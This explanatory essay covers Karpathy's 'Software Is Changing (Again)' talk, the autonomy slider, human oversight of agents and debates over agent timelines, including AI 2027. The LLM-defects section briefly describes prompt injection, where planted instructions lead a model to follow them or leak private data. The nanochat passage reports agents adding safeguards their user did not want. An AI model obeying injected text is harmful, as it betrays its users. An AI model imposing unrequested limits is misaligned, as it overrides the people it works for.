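# Andrej Karpathy's "Software Is Changing (Again)": Software 3.0, the autonomy slider and the "decade of agents"

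## What did Karpathy mean by Software 3.0?

Andrej Karpathy gave the 40-minute talk *Software Is Changing (Again)* on 17 June 2025 in San Francisco, at a free two-day conference that the startup investor Y Combinator held for computer science students. Karpathy, an AI researcher, had helped found OpenAI, directed AI at Tesla and started Eureka Labs, an education company. Y Combinator's *Join us at AI Startup School* announced 2,000 places, but a student who attended wrote in Brown CS's *Providence To San Francisco* (2026) that 2,500 were invited. The video went online on 19 June. Much of the talk draws on the five years Karpathy spent on Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, where neural networks gradually took over from hand-written code.

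Karpathy's central claim was that a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained to predict text, is a new kind of computer that people program in English. He called this way of programming Software 3.0. His practical advice was to build products whose autonomy the user can adjust and to expect full autonomy to take about a decade. This advice depends on his view of what an LLM is and where it fails.

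### Code, weights and prompts

Software 1.0 is ordinary code, the instructions people write for a computer. Software 2.0 is the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. Developers produce the weights by assembling a dataset and running an optimizer, a procedure that adjusts them until the network's outputs fit the examples. Software 3.0 is the prompt, the text that tells an LLM what to do.

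Karpathy illustrated the difference with sentiment classification, the task of labelling a piece of text as favourable or unfavourable. Suppose the text is a restaurant review: "The soup was cold but I'd go back tomorrow." A programmer working in Python might write lists of good and bad words and count the matches. If the program found "cold" on the bad list and no matches on the good list, it would wrongly label the review unfavourable, and the programmer would have to add another rule. A programmer training a network would collect many correctly labelled reviews and use an optimizer to find weights that reproduce the labels, then correct mistakes by improving the examples and training again. With an LLM, the programmer writes a few-shot prompt containing an instruction, a handful of labelled reviews, and the new, unlabelled review. The LLM supplies the missing label without any change to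 its weights, and the programmer corrects mistakes by rewording the instruction or swapping an example.

Karpathy gave prompting its own version number, 3.0, because earlier neural networks each did one job. AlexNet, the image recognizer he used as an example, could only sort pictures into categories. An LLM can classify, translate or answer reviews with the same weights, depending on the prompt.

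### From Autopilot to English

The numbering goes back to Karpathy's 2017 essay "Software 2.0". According to Latent.Space's 2023 newsletter essay *The Rise of the AI Engineer*, Karpathy contrasted hand-written code, which models logic precisely, with trained networks, which approximate it and can therefore handle problems that nobody knows how to spell out. The abstract of a later Karpathy talk, Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, describes developers' work shifting from designing algorithms to curating large, varied and clean datasets.

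Karpathy's evidence came from his work on Autopilot, whose software turned camera images and other inputs into steering and acceleration. It used a great deal of C++ code, along with some neural networks for image recognition. As the system improved, the networks grew and the engineers deleted C++. For example, neural networks replaced the code that combined images from different cameras and successive moments into a single picture. Karpathy told the students that the networks "ate through the software stack", and that LLMs were now doing the same to software in general.

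One example is weak support for that last step, and a car is where one would expect learned weights to win, because people have never managed to write good rules for seeing. Trencseni (2025), in *Karpathy*, a blog post on the talk, objected that neural networks have not replaced deterministic code elsewhere: operating system kernels, browsers, games and most business logic still run on it. Trencseni thought the change was in how people produce that code, with an LLM assisting on nearly every revision, and called this "Software 1.5".

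Karpathy took the step from weights to prompts in early 2023, when he posted that the hottest new programming language was English. The cognitive scientist Marcus doubted this in *The hottest new programming language is English! Or maybe not*, which reported that nearly four million people had viewed the post. Marcus pointed out that programming in English is an old goal. Charles Simonyi, who had led the development of Microsoft Word, founded a company in 2002 to pursue something similar. By June 2023 Karpathy (2023) was using the term Software 3.0 for prompting LLMs. He enjoyed the oddity that the prompt is code people design in English, and that its interpreter is itself Software 2.0.

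Vibe coding, a phrase from a February 2025 post by Karpathy, is easy to confuse with Software 3.0. It means building software by describing it to an LLM and paying little attention to the code that comes back. In the original wording, reprinted by the blogger mnehmos, the coder is to "forget that the code even exists". Vibe coding still produces an ordinary program that can run without an LLM, whereas in Software 3.0 the prompt is the program and the LLM runs it every time.

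MenuGen, a web app that Karpathy vibe coded, shows the difference. It takes a photo of a restaurant menu, reads the names of the dishes and generates a picture of each. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, a write-up of an on-stage conversation at an investor's conference, Karpathy (2026) described a version that needs little of the app's code, because the user gives the photo to Google's Gemini model and asks it to add the pictures to the menu itself.

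### A computer from the 1960s

If prompts are programs, the LLM is the machine that runs them, and Karpathy made three comparisons to describe that machine. One likens the way LLMs reach people to the supply of electricity. A laboratory spends capital to train the model, as a utility does to build a grid, and then sells metered access, priced per million tokens (the word fragments in which LLMs process text). Customers expect steady quality and no outages. Several leading LLMs had gone down in the days before the talk, and Karpathy called the result an "intelligence brownout".

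A large language model resembles a chip factory in that it is expensive to build, and the research behind the best models is kept secret within a few laboratories. Karpathy qualified the comparison because software is easier to copy and alter than a factory, which makes a laboratory's lead harder to defend.

Karpathy's favorite comparison for LLMs was with an operating system, the software that manages a computer's resources and runs its applications. The LLM acts as the processor, and the context window, the text an LLM can take into account at one time, acts as working memory. Tools and applications grow around this core. The market has divided much as it did for personal computers, with a few closed products like Windows and macOS and an open alternative like Linux, for which Karpathy tentatively suggested Meta's Llama family. An application such as the code editor Cursor can run on models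 from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as other programs run on Windows, Mac or Linux. The comparison is a little weaker here because changing operating systems is a nuisance that most people avoid for years, while Cursor's users can change models from a drop-down menu.

Karpathy compared the current stage of LLMs to computing in roughly the 1960s. Computation was then so expensive that institutions kept one large machine and many people shared its time through terminals. LLMs likewise run in distant data centres, which process many users' requests together in batches. Typing into ChatGPT reminded Karpathy of typing commands into a terminal, because nobody had yet invented a general graphical interface for LLMs. The LLM equivalent of the personal computer had not arrived either, though some people were already running models on Mac minis at home. In the written notes accompanying the video, Karpathy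 summarised all three comparisons by describing LLMs as a new operating system "fabbed by labs, and distributed like utilities (for now)".

Unlike the computers of the 1960s, LLMs reached the public first, which Karpathy found remarkable. The military used early computers for ballistics, and governments and large firms also had electricity, flight and GPS well before the public did. People used LLMs for everyday questions such as how to boil an egg. Karpathy's essay *Power to the people*, on which this part of the talk is based, argues that an LLM offers passable expertise in nearly everything, which helps a person who is expert in one thing at most more than an organization that already employs lawyers, engineers and analysts. Organizations also have to integrate old systems, obey regulations and deal with bureaucracy, and they have less room for error.

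In the essay, Karpathy put ChatGPT's weekly users at 400 million, a sounder figure than the "billions" in his talk. He also wrote that the reversal depends on money not being able to buy a much better model than the one everybody has, which was the case in 2025. Once it can, he expected large organizations and the rich to pull ahead again.

### People spirits

Karpathy needed another image for the ways LLMs misbehave, because an operating system does what its code specifies. He called LLMs "people spirits", meaning stochastic simulations of people. The simulator is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all LLMs, and it produces text one token at a time, with about the same amount of computation for each. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of human writing, so its behaviour comes to resemble human psychology, and it can recall more facts than any one person could.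 Karpathy then listed four defects in LLMs.

- **Hallucination.** LLMs make things up, and they have a poor sense of what they do and do not know.
- **Jagged intelligence.** An LLM may outdo people on hard problems and then insist that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or that "strawberry" contains two r's. In an earlier post, which Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, reproduced alongside notes on the talk, Karpathy contrasted this with people, whose abilities tend to improve together from birth to adulthood.
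- **Amnesia.** A new colleague learns how an organization works and gets better at the job. An LLM's weights stay fixed after training, and its context window empties between sessions, so whoever uses it must supply the background again. Karpathy recommended the film *Memento*, whose hero cannot form new memories.
- **Gullibility.** An attacker can plant instructions in text that the LLM will process, a trick known as prompt injection, and the LLM may follow them or leak private data.

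Jaggedness was still central to Karpathy's account in 2026, and by then he had an explanation for it. In the Sequoia conversation, he said a model's strengths depend on whether a computer can check answers in a field automatically, which lets the model practise there, and on how much attention the laboratories give that field in training. Mathematics and programming do well on both counts, but models could still make strange mistakes in them. For example, a coding agent working on MenuGen matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, although people often use one address to pay and another to log in.

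Workarounds for the amnesia had emerged. Karpathy described having an LLM compile documents into a lasting set of linked notes that it could consult later, which stores knowledge in files without changing the model's weights. The 2026 account covers hallucination and gullibility less directly, but its advice to inspect every change, limit an agent's permissions and keep its actions open to audit implies that these faults remain.

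### Is a prompt a program?

Programmers who discussed the talk online objected more to the word "program" than to the list of defects. They argued that English tolerates ambiguity, while a programming language makes the writer settle the details and a compiler rejects some of what is left unsettled. Defenders of the word replied that programmers had already given up detail when they moved from machine instructions to higher-level languages, and that even C++ leaves some cases undefined, such as certain sums too large to store. The reply is correct but weak, because a C++ programmer can look up which cases the language leaves undefined, and no such list exists for English.

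The complaint about repeatability covers two problems, randomness and sensitivity to wording. LLMs usually choose each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers, but this is largely a matter of settings, and a model running on one's own machine can be made to give almost exactly the same answer each time. No setting removes the sensitivity to wording, so a small change to a prompt can still alter the answer in ways nobody can foresee. A conventional program given bad input will often stop with an error that an engineer can reproduce and fix for good, whereas an LLM is more likely to return a tidy, plausible answer that is wrong. One commenter used an LLM, with the randomness set to zero, to sort about 1,400 cocktail recipes into database fields, and gave up after it repeatedly misfiled the spirits and ignored instructions about units. This is one person's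 experience, so it illustrates the problem but is little evidence of how often it happens.

The best counterargument is that precision has drawbacks too. Karpathy's 2026 example was the installer for OpenClaw, an AI agent program. A conventional installation script has to cover every kind of computer it might run on, so it accumulates special cases. OpenClaw's makers instead gave users a block of text to paste into an agent they already had. The agent would then examine the machine, install the program and deal with errors as they arose. Few people would want a bank to calculate interest this way, but vagueness about the steps does little harm in a job where conditions vary and success is easy to see.

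Most working systems combine LLMs with ordinary code. For example, to compare foods by calories per 100 grams, a developer can have the LLM copy the figure and unit from each label and do the arithmetic in a few lines of Python. Shawn Wang, an engineer who writes as swyx and runs the Latent.Space newsletter, has argued since 2023 that "Software 3.0" should refer to this combination, using the slogan "1+2=3". Wang said the combination explains the whole advantage that engineers who build around LLMs have over those who only write prompts, but offered no measurement. Wang and Karpathy disagree less than they appear to. Karpathy's 2023 post had already acknowledged that LLM products need a lot of "glue code". In 2025, Karpathy endorsed "context engineering" as a better name for the work than "prompt engineering", because a serious application has to assemble far more than a short request (Willison,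 2025).

Karpathy also replied to an online critic who had said that code, weights and prompts would coexist as tools for different jobs. Karpathy agreed, and conceded that version numbers were a confusing choice because they usually imply improvement, when he had only meant to separate very different categories of software. Parts of the talk support that reading, such as his advice that students become fluent in all three. But he also described new software "eating through the stack", and the notes to the video refer to a "major version upgrade". He had not dropped the idea of succession by the 2026 conversation, in which he imagined computers where a neural network is in charge and conventional processors help it with tasks that still need exact answers. He expected to get there "piece by piece".

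## What is the autonomy slider, and why build suits before robots?

The autonomy slider is a control, or a set of modes, that lets the user of an AI product choose how much of a task to hand over. Karpathy's main example was the code editor Cursor, as it worked in June 2025. Pressing Tab accepted the model's suggestion for completing a line, which left the programmer doing most of the work. Command-K had the model change a selected block of code, Command-L had it change a whole file, and Command-I let it change anything in the repository, the full set of files in a project. Perplexity, an AI search engine, offered a similar choice between a quick search, "research" and "deep research", which took about ten minutes.

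According to Wang, the slide also showed Tesla's Autopilot, with settings from Level 1 to Level 4. It fits oddly with the other two examples because Tesla's engineers moved the slider over years, as the car became able to do more, whereas a Cursor user may change modes several times an hour, depending on how hard the task is. Karpathy used "slider" for both, but when he ended the talk by predicting that it would move from left to right over roughly the next decade, he meant the slow change that developers make.

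The right setting for a user depends on trust and risk. In *Autonomy Sliders*, the newsletter writer andrewships suggests how the idea might apply to contract review. At the low end, the software would highlight risky clauses. Further up it would propose edits, and at the top it would negotiate standard terms with low-risk counterparties. A lawyer could start low, raise the setting as they come to trust the software, and lower it again when the software reaches its limits.

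### What else a good LLM app does

Karpathy saw three other features in Cursor that he thought good LLM applications would share. The application manages the context, so users don't have to paste code and error reports into a chat window. It also coordinates calls to several models. For one request in Cursor, an embedding model helps find the relevant files, a chat model writes the change, and another model applies it to the code. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, written that December, Karpathy added that applications have to balance performance against cost when they chain calls this way.

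The remaining feature is a visual interface suited to the work, and Karpathy thought people underrated it. Cursor shows a proposed change as a diff, with added lines in green and deleted lines in red, and the programmer accepts or rejects it with a keystroke. Reading a description of the same change would take longer. Perplexity's citations similarly let the user open a source and check whether it supports the answer.

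Most software has nothing like this yet. Karpathy asked the students who maintained products to consider whether an LLM could see and do everything a human user can, and how a person would supervise it. For example, nobody had settled what a diff should look like in Photoshop.

### The suit and the leash

Karpathy illustrated the autonomy slider with Iron Man's suit. In the films, the suit gives Tony Stark strength and information while he wears it, but it can also fly off and find him by itself. Developers can likewise build augmentations, which a person drives, or agents, which act alone. While LLMs remained so fallible, Karpathy advised building "less Iron Man robots and more Iron Man suits", meaning partially autonomous products rather than flashy demos of autonomous agents. He still wanted every product to have a slider, and its makers to think about how to make it more autonomous.

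The argument for suits starts from the fact that LLMs can be wrong in ways that are hard to predict, so a person has to check their work. Because the model drafts in seconds, checking soon takes up most of the time. The aim is then to speed up the whole generation–verification loop, in which the AI repeatedly produces work and a person checks it. Developers can do this by making the work easier to check and by keeping the AI "on the leash", so that each piece of work is small.

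A faster model can save only so much time if a person still has to check its work. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a change and another 60 to review it. An LLM that writes the change in 1 minute cuts the total from 120 minutes to 61, and an infinitely fast one would save only one minute more. A better display that cut the review to 20 minutes would bring the total from 61 minutes down to 21.

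Help from a computer can even make operators perform worse. In *Ironies of Automation*, an essay on industrial control rooms and flight decks, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) cited an experiment in which performance fell when operators had a computer to aid them. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their workload.

Karpathy therefore asked for one small, concrete change at a time. A 1,000-line diff was no use to him, however quickly it arrived, because he still had to check it for bugs and security holes. He also recommended spending longer on the prompt, since a vague request often produces work that fails the check, and the programmer then has to ask again.

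A fixed plan can keep an AI on a leash, even without a limit on how much it produces at once. Karpathy doubted that a student could just tell ChatGPT to teach physics, because he thought the model would lose its way. He preferred two applications, one to help a teacher create a course and another to take students through it. The teacher can inspect and correct the course, which also holds the AI to a fixed syllabus and sequence of projects.

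### Works once, works always

Karpathy's caution about robots came from self-driving cars. In 2013, a friend at Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, took him for a half-hour ride on Palo Alto's highways and streets, and the car needed no intervention. Karpathy concluded that self-driving was imminent. Twelve years later, he told the students that engineers were still working on it and that people still remotely helped many cars that looked driverless.

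He called the difference between such a ride and a dependable service the demo-to-product gap. Wang's account of the talk, pieced together from attendees' posts, gives his formula for it as "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In Python, `any()` is true if at least one item in a list is true, and `all()` only if every item is. A self-driving car can therefore give a good demo by handling one route, but to be a product it has to handle every route its customers take. The formula is not in the transcript of the published video, where Karpathy goes straight from the ride to saying that software is tricky in the same way.

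Karpathy explained this more fully in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described getting from a demonstration to a product as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three, and each nine takes about the same amount of work. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. If he is right, a demonstration that looks nearly finished may be a small part of the work. But the claim that each nine takes equal work is a rule of thumb from one engineer's experience, and Karpathy offered no measurements for it.

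Each extra nine of reliability matters more for agents because they work in many steps. If a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins the result, and each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step the chance is about 90%, and at 99.99% it is about 99%. This assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Real agents often notice a failed step and try again, but they can also build on an early misunderstanding, which makes later errors more likely.

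The same calculation shows why it helps to keep the agent on a leash. Suppose a person checks a 100-step task after every ten steps and catches every mistake. If each step is 99% reliable, each batch of ten has about a 90% chance of being right, so the person should expect to send back about one batch during the task. Without those checks, the agent would get the task wrong nearly two times out of three.

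Cars need many nines of reliability because crashes kill people, and Karpathy thought production software was similar, since one error can expose the Social Security numbers of millions of people. He exempted vibe coding, where little is at stake. His argument is a good one for banks and hospitals, but it applies to less of the world's software than the comparison with driving suggests. By Patel's figures, a human driver makes a mistake only about every 400,000 miles, or seven years, and he pointed out that a coding agent that had to match that would be much harder to release. Karpathy answered that software is in some ways harder than driving, because driving is a single task and general programming is much broader.

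Patel also argued that self-driving teams had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which LLM developers now get with the model, so applying an LLM to a new use might be more like taking a working car to a new city. Karpathy was not sure how much the models already provided, and thought they still had too many gaps for the comparison to hold. Another copy of a model does cost far less than another car, and Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. He therefore expected faster adoption, though law, insurance and public opinion would still slow it down.

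### A demo in hours and a week of clicking

Karpathy ran into the gap between demo and product himself when he built MenuGen, an app that generates pictures of the dishes on a menu. He had a version running on his laptop within hours, but needed another week to put it on the web. In *Vibe coding MenuGen*, he wrote that he felt 80% done when the first web page appeared, but was actually closer to 20%.

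Cursor and Anthropic's Claude wrote all the code. Karpathy spent most of his time in the browser, opening accounts, copying keys and changing settings. The app would not run on Vercel, the hosting service, because the file with his secret keys had stayed on his laptop, as it should. He took an hour to work out that he had to enter the keys by hand. Clerk, the login service, required him to have his own domain name, and to set up Google logins he also had to register a project with Google. Claude's knowledge was out of date, and it once wrote about 1,000 lines of code for an apparently obsolete version of Clerk's software. Karpathy thought of quitting and asked, "How are we supposed to be automating society by 2027 like this?"

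Few of these delays came from the march of nines. The model made mistakes, but most of the week went on services designed for a person to click through, and the companies behind them can change that. So MenuGen is better evidence that these services weren't ready for agents in 2025 than that agents needed many years of improvement.

The last part of the talk was accordingly about building for agents. People use software through screens and programs use it through APIs, the interfaces that let one program call another. Karpathy regarded agents as a new kind of user, computers that behave somewhat like people, and had several suggestions for serving them:

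- A website can carry a file called `llms.txt` that describes it in plain text, much as `robots.txt` advises the programs that crawl the web for search engines.
- Documentation can be in Markdown, a simple text format that LLMs read easily. Vercel and the payments company Stripe had begun to offer this.
- Instructions to "click" can become commands that an agent can run. Vercel was replacing each one with a command for curl, a tool that sends web requests from a terminal.
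- Services can connect to agents directly through Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a common format for giving models access to tools and data.

Good documentation helps an LLM even when a person has to paste it in. Karpathy wanted to make an animation with Manim, the library behind 3Blue1Brown's mathematics videos. Instead of learning the library, he gave an LLM the entire manual, described the animation and got what he wanted.

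Karpathy said agents could already click through software, but that this was expensive and harder for them, so it was still worth making software easier for them to use. He expected a long tail of software that nobody would ever adapt, which agents could use only by clicking.

### People make poor supervisors

A suit's safety depends on the person wearing it, and the engineers behind Karpathy's faultless ride already had reason to worry about that person. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a trial in autumn 2012 in which Google employees used self-driving Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They promised in writing to pay attention at all times and knew that a camera was recording them, but one still turned round at 65 miles an hour to search the back seat for a laptop and charge a phone.

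The engineers looked at ways to keep drivers alert, but outside studies were discouraging. In one study, drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and in another, some took up to 17 seconds, long enough for a car at highway speed to travel more than a quarter of a mile. The project dropped partial autonomy and aimed for cars that needed no driver. The engineers suspected that keeping a bored person's attention was about as hard as getting a car to drive itself.

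Bainbridge had reached much the same view decades earlier. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators also lose skills they don't practise, and then have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong. Better automation gives them less practice, so the most successful systems may need the most investment in operator training.

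The best defence of Karpathy's advice is that reviewing a diff differs from watching a road. A proposed change can wait, and it does nothing until the programmer accepts it. The reviewer has something specific to examine, and small changes help keep the task active. Bainbridge's recommendations also support keeping AI on a leash, since she wanted a computer under human supervision to use methods the operator could follow and to work at a pace the operator could keep up with.

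This defence works best at the low end of the slider. Further up, the agent makes more changes between checks. As models improve, most of those changes will be fine, so people stop checking carefully. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that months later, when Karpathy had handed most of his own coding to agents, he still advised programmers to "watch them like a hawk". Bainbridge's evidence suggests that few people can do that for long.

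She proposed leaving the monitoring to automatic alarms. The nearest equivalent for programmers is an automated check, such as a test that fails when the code misbehaves. In the Hacker News thread *Andrej Karpathy: Software in the era of AI*, the commenter practal proposed going further with formal verification, in which a computer checks a proof that a program meets its specification. Another commenter replied that translating an English request into a formal specification can also go wrong. A person using formal verification would have less code to read, but would still have to check that the specification described the right thing.

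### Some programmers want a longer leash

Other programmers disliked the short loop for a more practical reason. In the same Hacker News thread, sothatsit said that working closely with an LLM was tedious and that it was easy to switch off mentally while waiting for each answer. This programmer preferred to hand over a whole problem, work on something else, and come back to accept the result or adjust the prompt. In *A Year Of Vibes*, Armin Ronacher (2025) also recalled moving away from close supervision. By June 2025, the month of Karpathy's talk, Ronacher had switched from Cursor to Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and was using it "almost entirely hands-off".

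One Hacker News commenter replied that a tighter loop need not mean more back-and-forth, and that an AI that understood the programmer well enough would need fewer exchanges. That keeps the word "tight" but gives up Karpathy's insistence on small pieces. A better reply is that delegation also has a loop, with a longer cycle, and saves time if the person has other work to do meanwhile and can judge the result without reading every line. Another commenter did roughly this, asking the LLM for code and tests and then trying out the product, often without reading the code. Whether that is sensible depends on how much harm a hidden fault would do. These are a few people's preferences, but they show that the fastest loop for one task may not be the best use of a programmer's day.

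### One scale for two quantities

Engineers drew up scales of automation long before Cursor. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank, who in 1978 described ten levels for remotely controlled undersea equipment. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split the scale by function, so that a system could be highly automated in gathering information but much less so in acting on it. The best-known descendant is the car industry's levels of driving automation.

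A single scale can hide the difference between what a system can do and what its owner lets it do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. Its five levels describe the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. A very capable agent may have little autonomy because it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only use a calculator may have a great deal if it processes figures in the background all day with nobody watching.

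*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for use inside ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do, which sets an upper limit on what it may do. They then choose how much to allow by considering the risk, who is accountable and whether the agent's actions can be undone. A coding agent that saves changes to a repository is a candidate for more freedom because a programmer can reverse the changes, but an equally capable agent that sends commands to a chemical plant is not.

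Part of this criticism doesn't apply to Cursor's slider. The user can run the same model in any mode, so the choice of mode sets the model's permissions and doesn't measure its ability. Karpathy's forecast does conflate permission with ability, because it has the slider moving toward more autonomy as models improve, as though better models ought to have more freedom. Cursor's modes also measure how much code the model may change, which is a poor guide to danger. A one-line change to a live payment system can do more harm than a rewrite of an experimental project.

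Coding tools have therefore added finer controls. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes agents that let the developer set a separate permission for each tool: always allow, allow case by case or forbid. An agent might read files freely but have to ask before deleting one. The coding agent in *Hedwig* (2026) infers such rules from the developer's behaviour, including which actions developers approve and how carefully they review changes. The developer can inspect its stored preferences, and the agent asks for guidance when it is uncertain or departs from the plan.

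## What did the "decade of agents" predict, and how did people expecting faster progress reply?

Karpathy offered "the decade of agents" as a correction to a slogan, the claim that 2025 was "the year of agents". The slogan made him "very concerned", Karpathy told the students, because software is tricky in the way that driving is. The correction and the rest of the talk together make four claims that people could later check:

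- 2025 would not be the year of agents.
- The successful products of the next few years would be partially autonomous.
- People would have to stay in the loop for "quite some time".
- The autonomy slider would move from left to right over roughly ten years.

Karpathy attached no probabilities or milestones to these predictions, and parts of them are hard to prove wrong. "Quite some time" could mean three years or thirty, and the claim about products is partly advice. The ten-year figure is probably best read as a forecast of when people can use a fully autonomous mode for serious work without checking the result, since Cursor already had such a mode when he spoke. On that reading, he was too cautious if most companies work that way by 2028, and too optimistic if programmers still have to read every diff in 2035.

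Karpathy expected automation to come. He called it "in principle possible" and thought self-driving was now certain to succeed. He and the people who expected faster progress mostly disagreed about how soon automation would arrive.

### An agent you could hire

The forecast became more specific on 17 October 2025, when Patel published the interview. He opened it by asking why this would be the decade of agents and not the year. Karpathy answered that the industry was over-predicting, and that by an agent he meant something like an employee or intern you would hire. He used coding agents daily and found them extremely impressive, but said nobody could yet give them an intern's job.

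Karpathy said that agents lacked intelligence, were not multimodal enough (they handled images and sound less well than text), and could not reliably operate a computer through its screen. They also lacked continual learning, which would cure the amnesia he had described in the talk. He compared a person's waking day to a context window that fills up, and thought that sleep distils some of it into the brain, a stage that LLMs lacked. He imagined that each user might one day have a model with its own small set of weights, which would change with experience.

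Patel asked why this should take ten years and not one or fifty. Karpathy said that he had spent about 15 years watching people make predictions about AI, and that these problems felt solvable but hard. He reached his number without a model, by averaging out his impressions, and said it "just feels like a decade".

Karpathy's prediction drew partly on the field's history. After 2013 much of the field, including the early OpenAI, trained agents to play Atari and other games, which he later considered a misstep. His own project at OpenAI was an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages. The project was far too early, because an agent that clicks at random almost never completes a task and so gets almost no reward to learn from. Developers first needed language models that could already interpret what was on the page. Karpathy also recalled the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's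 prediction that AI would replace radiologists, whose numbers had since grown.

### Whose definition?

Karpathy did not know who had coined the slogan he was answering. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had called 2025 "the year of AI agents", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributed a similar declaration to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

The programmer Simon Willison had accepted the slogan the day before he heard the interview. In a note on *AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) explained that he and Karpathy used the word "agent" differently. Willison meant an LLM that runs tools in a loop, for example one that edits a file, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. Coding agents of that kind had already arrived and were very good. He agreed that a replacement for a human worker that learns on the job was "definitely" not coming in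 2025.

That settles most of the argument about 2025, since both men could be right, but not the argument about the ten years. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Mowshowitz still thought the slogan premature, and suggested that people would start to get a lot of value from agents outside programming in 2026. But he called a decade "an eternity" for agents, and supposed that Karpathy must be using a standard close to artificial general intelligence (AGI).

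People also define AGI differently. Karpathy kept OpenAI's original definition, a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He observed that people now quietly leave out physical work, which is a large concession. Miessler (2025), in *Why I Think Karpathy is Wrong on the AGI Timeline*, called Karpathy's definition a good pure one but not the best to use at the time, and wanted to judge whole AI systems, not just the LLMs inside them. A looser definition gives an earlier date even when the forecaster expects the same events, so comparing two people's dates is only useful once it is clear what each means by AGI.

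### AI 2027

Some people expected far more than useful coding agents, and soon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was predicting AI better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. A week before Karpathy's talk, OpenAI's Sam Altman had written that humanity was past the "event horizon". *Past the event horizon?* (Kahn, 2025) explained the term as the point where AI begins to improve itself.

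The most detailed account of how this might happen was AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, a fictional laboratory builds agents that can take over its programming. It runs many copies of them on AI research, which speeds up the research and leads to agents that are even better at it. By the end of 2027 the laboratory has systems well beyond human ability. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median estimates were later.

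Karpathy probably had this scenario in mind. Wang ended his recap of the talk with the words "Less AGI 2027 and flashy demos that don't work". The phrase isn't in the transcript, but an anonymous viewer in the Hacker News thread *Software in the era of AI* noticed a slide with "AGI 2027" crossed out and took it for a reference to the scenario's website. Karpathy most likely showed the words without saying them. The viewer's account is thin evidence, but it fits Wang's wording.

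The scenario's authors later moved their dates back. Dan Schwarz's forecasting company, FutureSearch, had given later dates than theirs in April 2025, and Schwarz took the change as light evidence that FutureSearch had erred less. He added that if a world-transforming takeoff comes in 2029 or 2032, as the authors had come to think, they will still have been closer to the truth than FutureSearch. Both dates fall within Karpathy's decade, and a takeoff is a much bigger event than the arrival of an agent one could hire as an intern.

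### Eight thousand lines

Patel put the case for a takeoff to Karpathy. If coding agents can build whole applications, a laboratory could set a million of them to work on finding improvements to AI. Karpathy replied that he had found agents of little use in writing nanochat, a project he had just finished. Nanochat is a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every stage of building a small ChatGPT-like chatbot.

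The models struggled with nanochat because its code is unusual. It was trained on eight processors, which have to share their results during training. Most programmers use a standard component for this, but Karpathy had written his own. The models kept producing code that used the standard component. They also added safeguards he didn't want and used outdated commands. He found autocomplete more useful, and let the models write freely only where the code was routine, or where he had tests and a version he understood to compare it with.

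When Patel suggested that this mattered for AI 2027, Karpathy agreed that it was why his timelines were longer. Models were weak at writing code nobody had written before, and AI research needs such code. Mowshowitz accepted this as relevant evidence for a later date, but pointed out that Karpathy has very high standards and works on problems that are unusually hard for a model.

Nanochat is good evidence about the agents of autumn 2025. But much AI research is also routine programming, and Patel noted that nanochat's improvements were already in published papers. Karpathy replied that the models had learned these techniques but couldn't fit them into his program. This fault would cause a ten-year delay only if it were slow to fix, and nanochat is not evidence of that.

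### Will the next ten years resemble the last ten?

Karpathy expected slow repairs because he thought AI progress came from many kinds of improvement at once, with none dominating. He had once rebuilt a 1989 network that the researcher Yann LeCun used to read handwritten digits, and halved its error by applying 33 years of better algorithms. To reduce the error further, he had to add ten times as much training data and train for longer. He expected data, chips, software and algorithms to each keep getting somewhat better, and used the change between 2015 and 2025 as a guide to the change by 2035.

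Mowshowitz disagreed with both steps. He argued that a developer can make up for one weakness by spending more on everything else. He expected that a model with GPT-3's 2020 architecture would still improve a great deal if it had modern budgets and modern techniques in every other respect. He thought developers could also make up for a weakness in continual learning by putting a lot of background into the context window and improving the model's memory in other ways, and he believed that few people had seriously tried. In his view, the main things holding agents back outside programming were missing context and some fiddly details of using a computer.

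The 1989 network partly supports both men's positions. Better algorithms halved the error with no new data, so progress on one front can achieve a lot. But to reduce the error further, Karpathy needed progress on the other fronts too. It would take experiments to show whether an agent with a huge context window and good notes is close enough to one that learns, and neither man offered any.

The disagreement about pace matters more. Mowshowitz thought it "rather crazy" to expect 2025 to 2035 to look like 2015 to 2025, because investment had become enormous and AI was already speeding up AI research. He also argued that major milestones have come faster over time, with billions of years passing before multicellular life, thousands between farming and industry, and only a few between the first useful LLMs and GPT-5. The historical argument is the weakest of these, because anyone listing milestones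 backwards from the present will remember more of the recent ones. The point about research is stronger. If AI shortens the work of building better AI, even modestly, the past decade is a poor guide to the next one.

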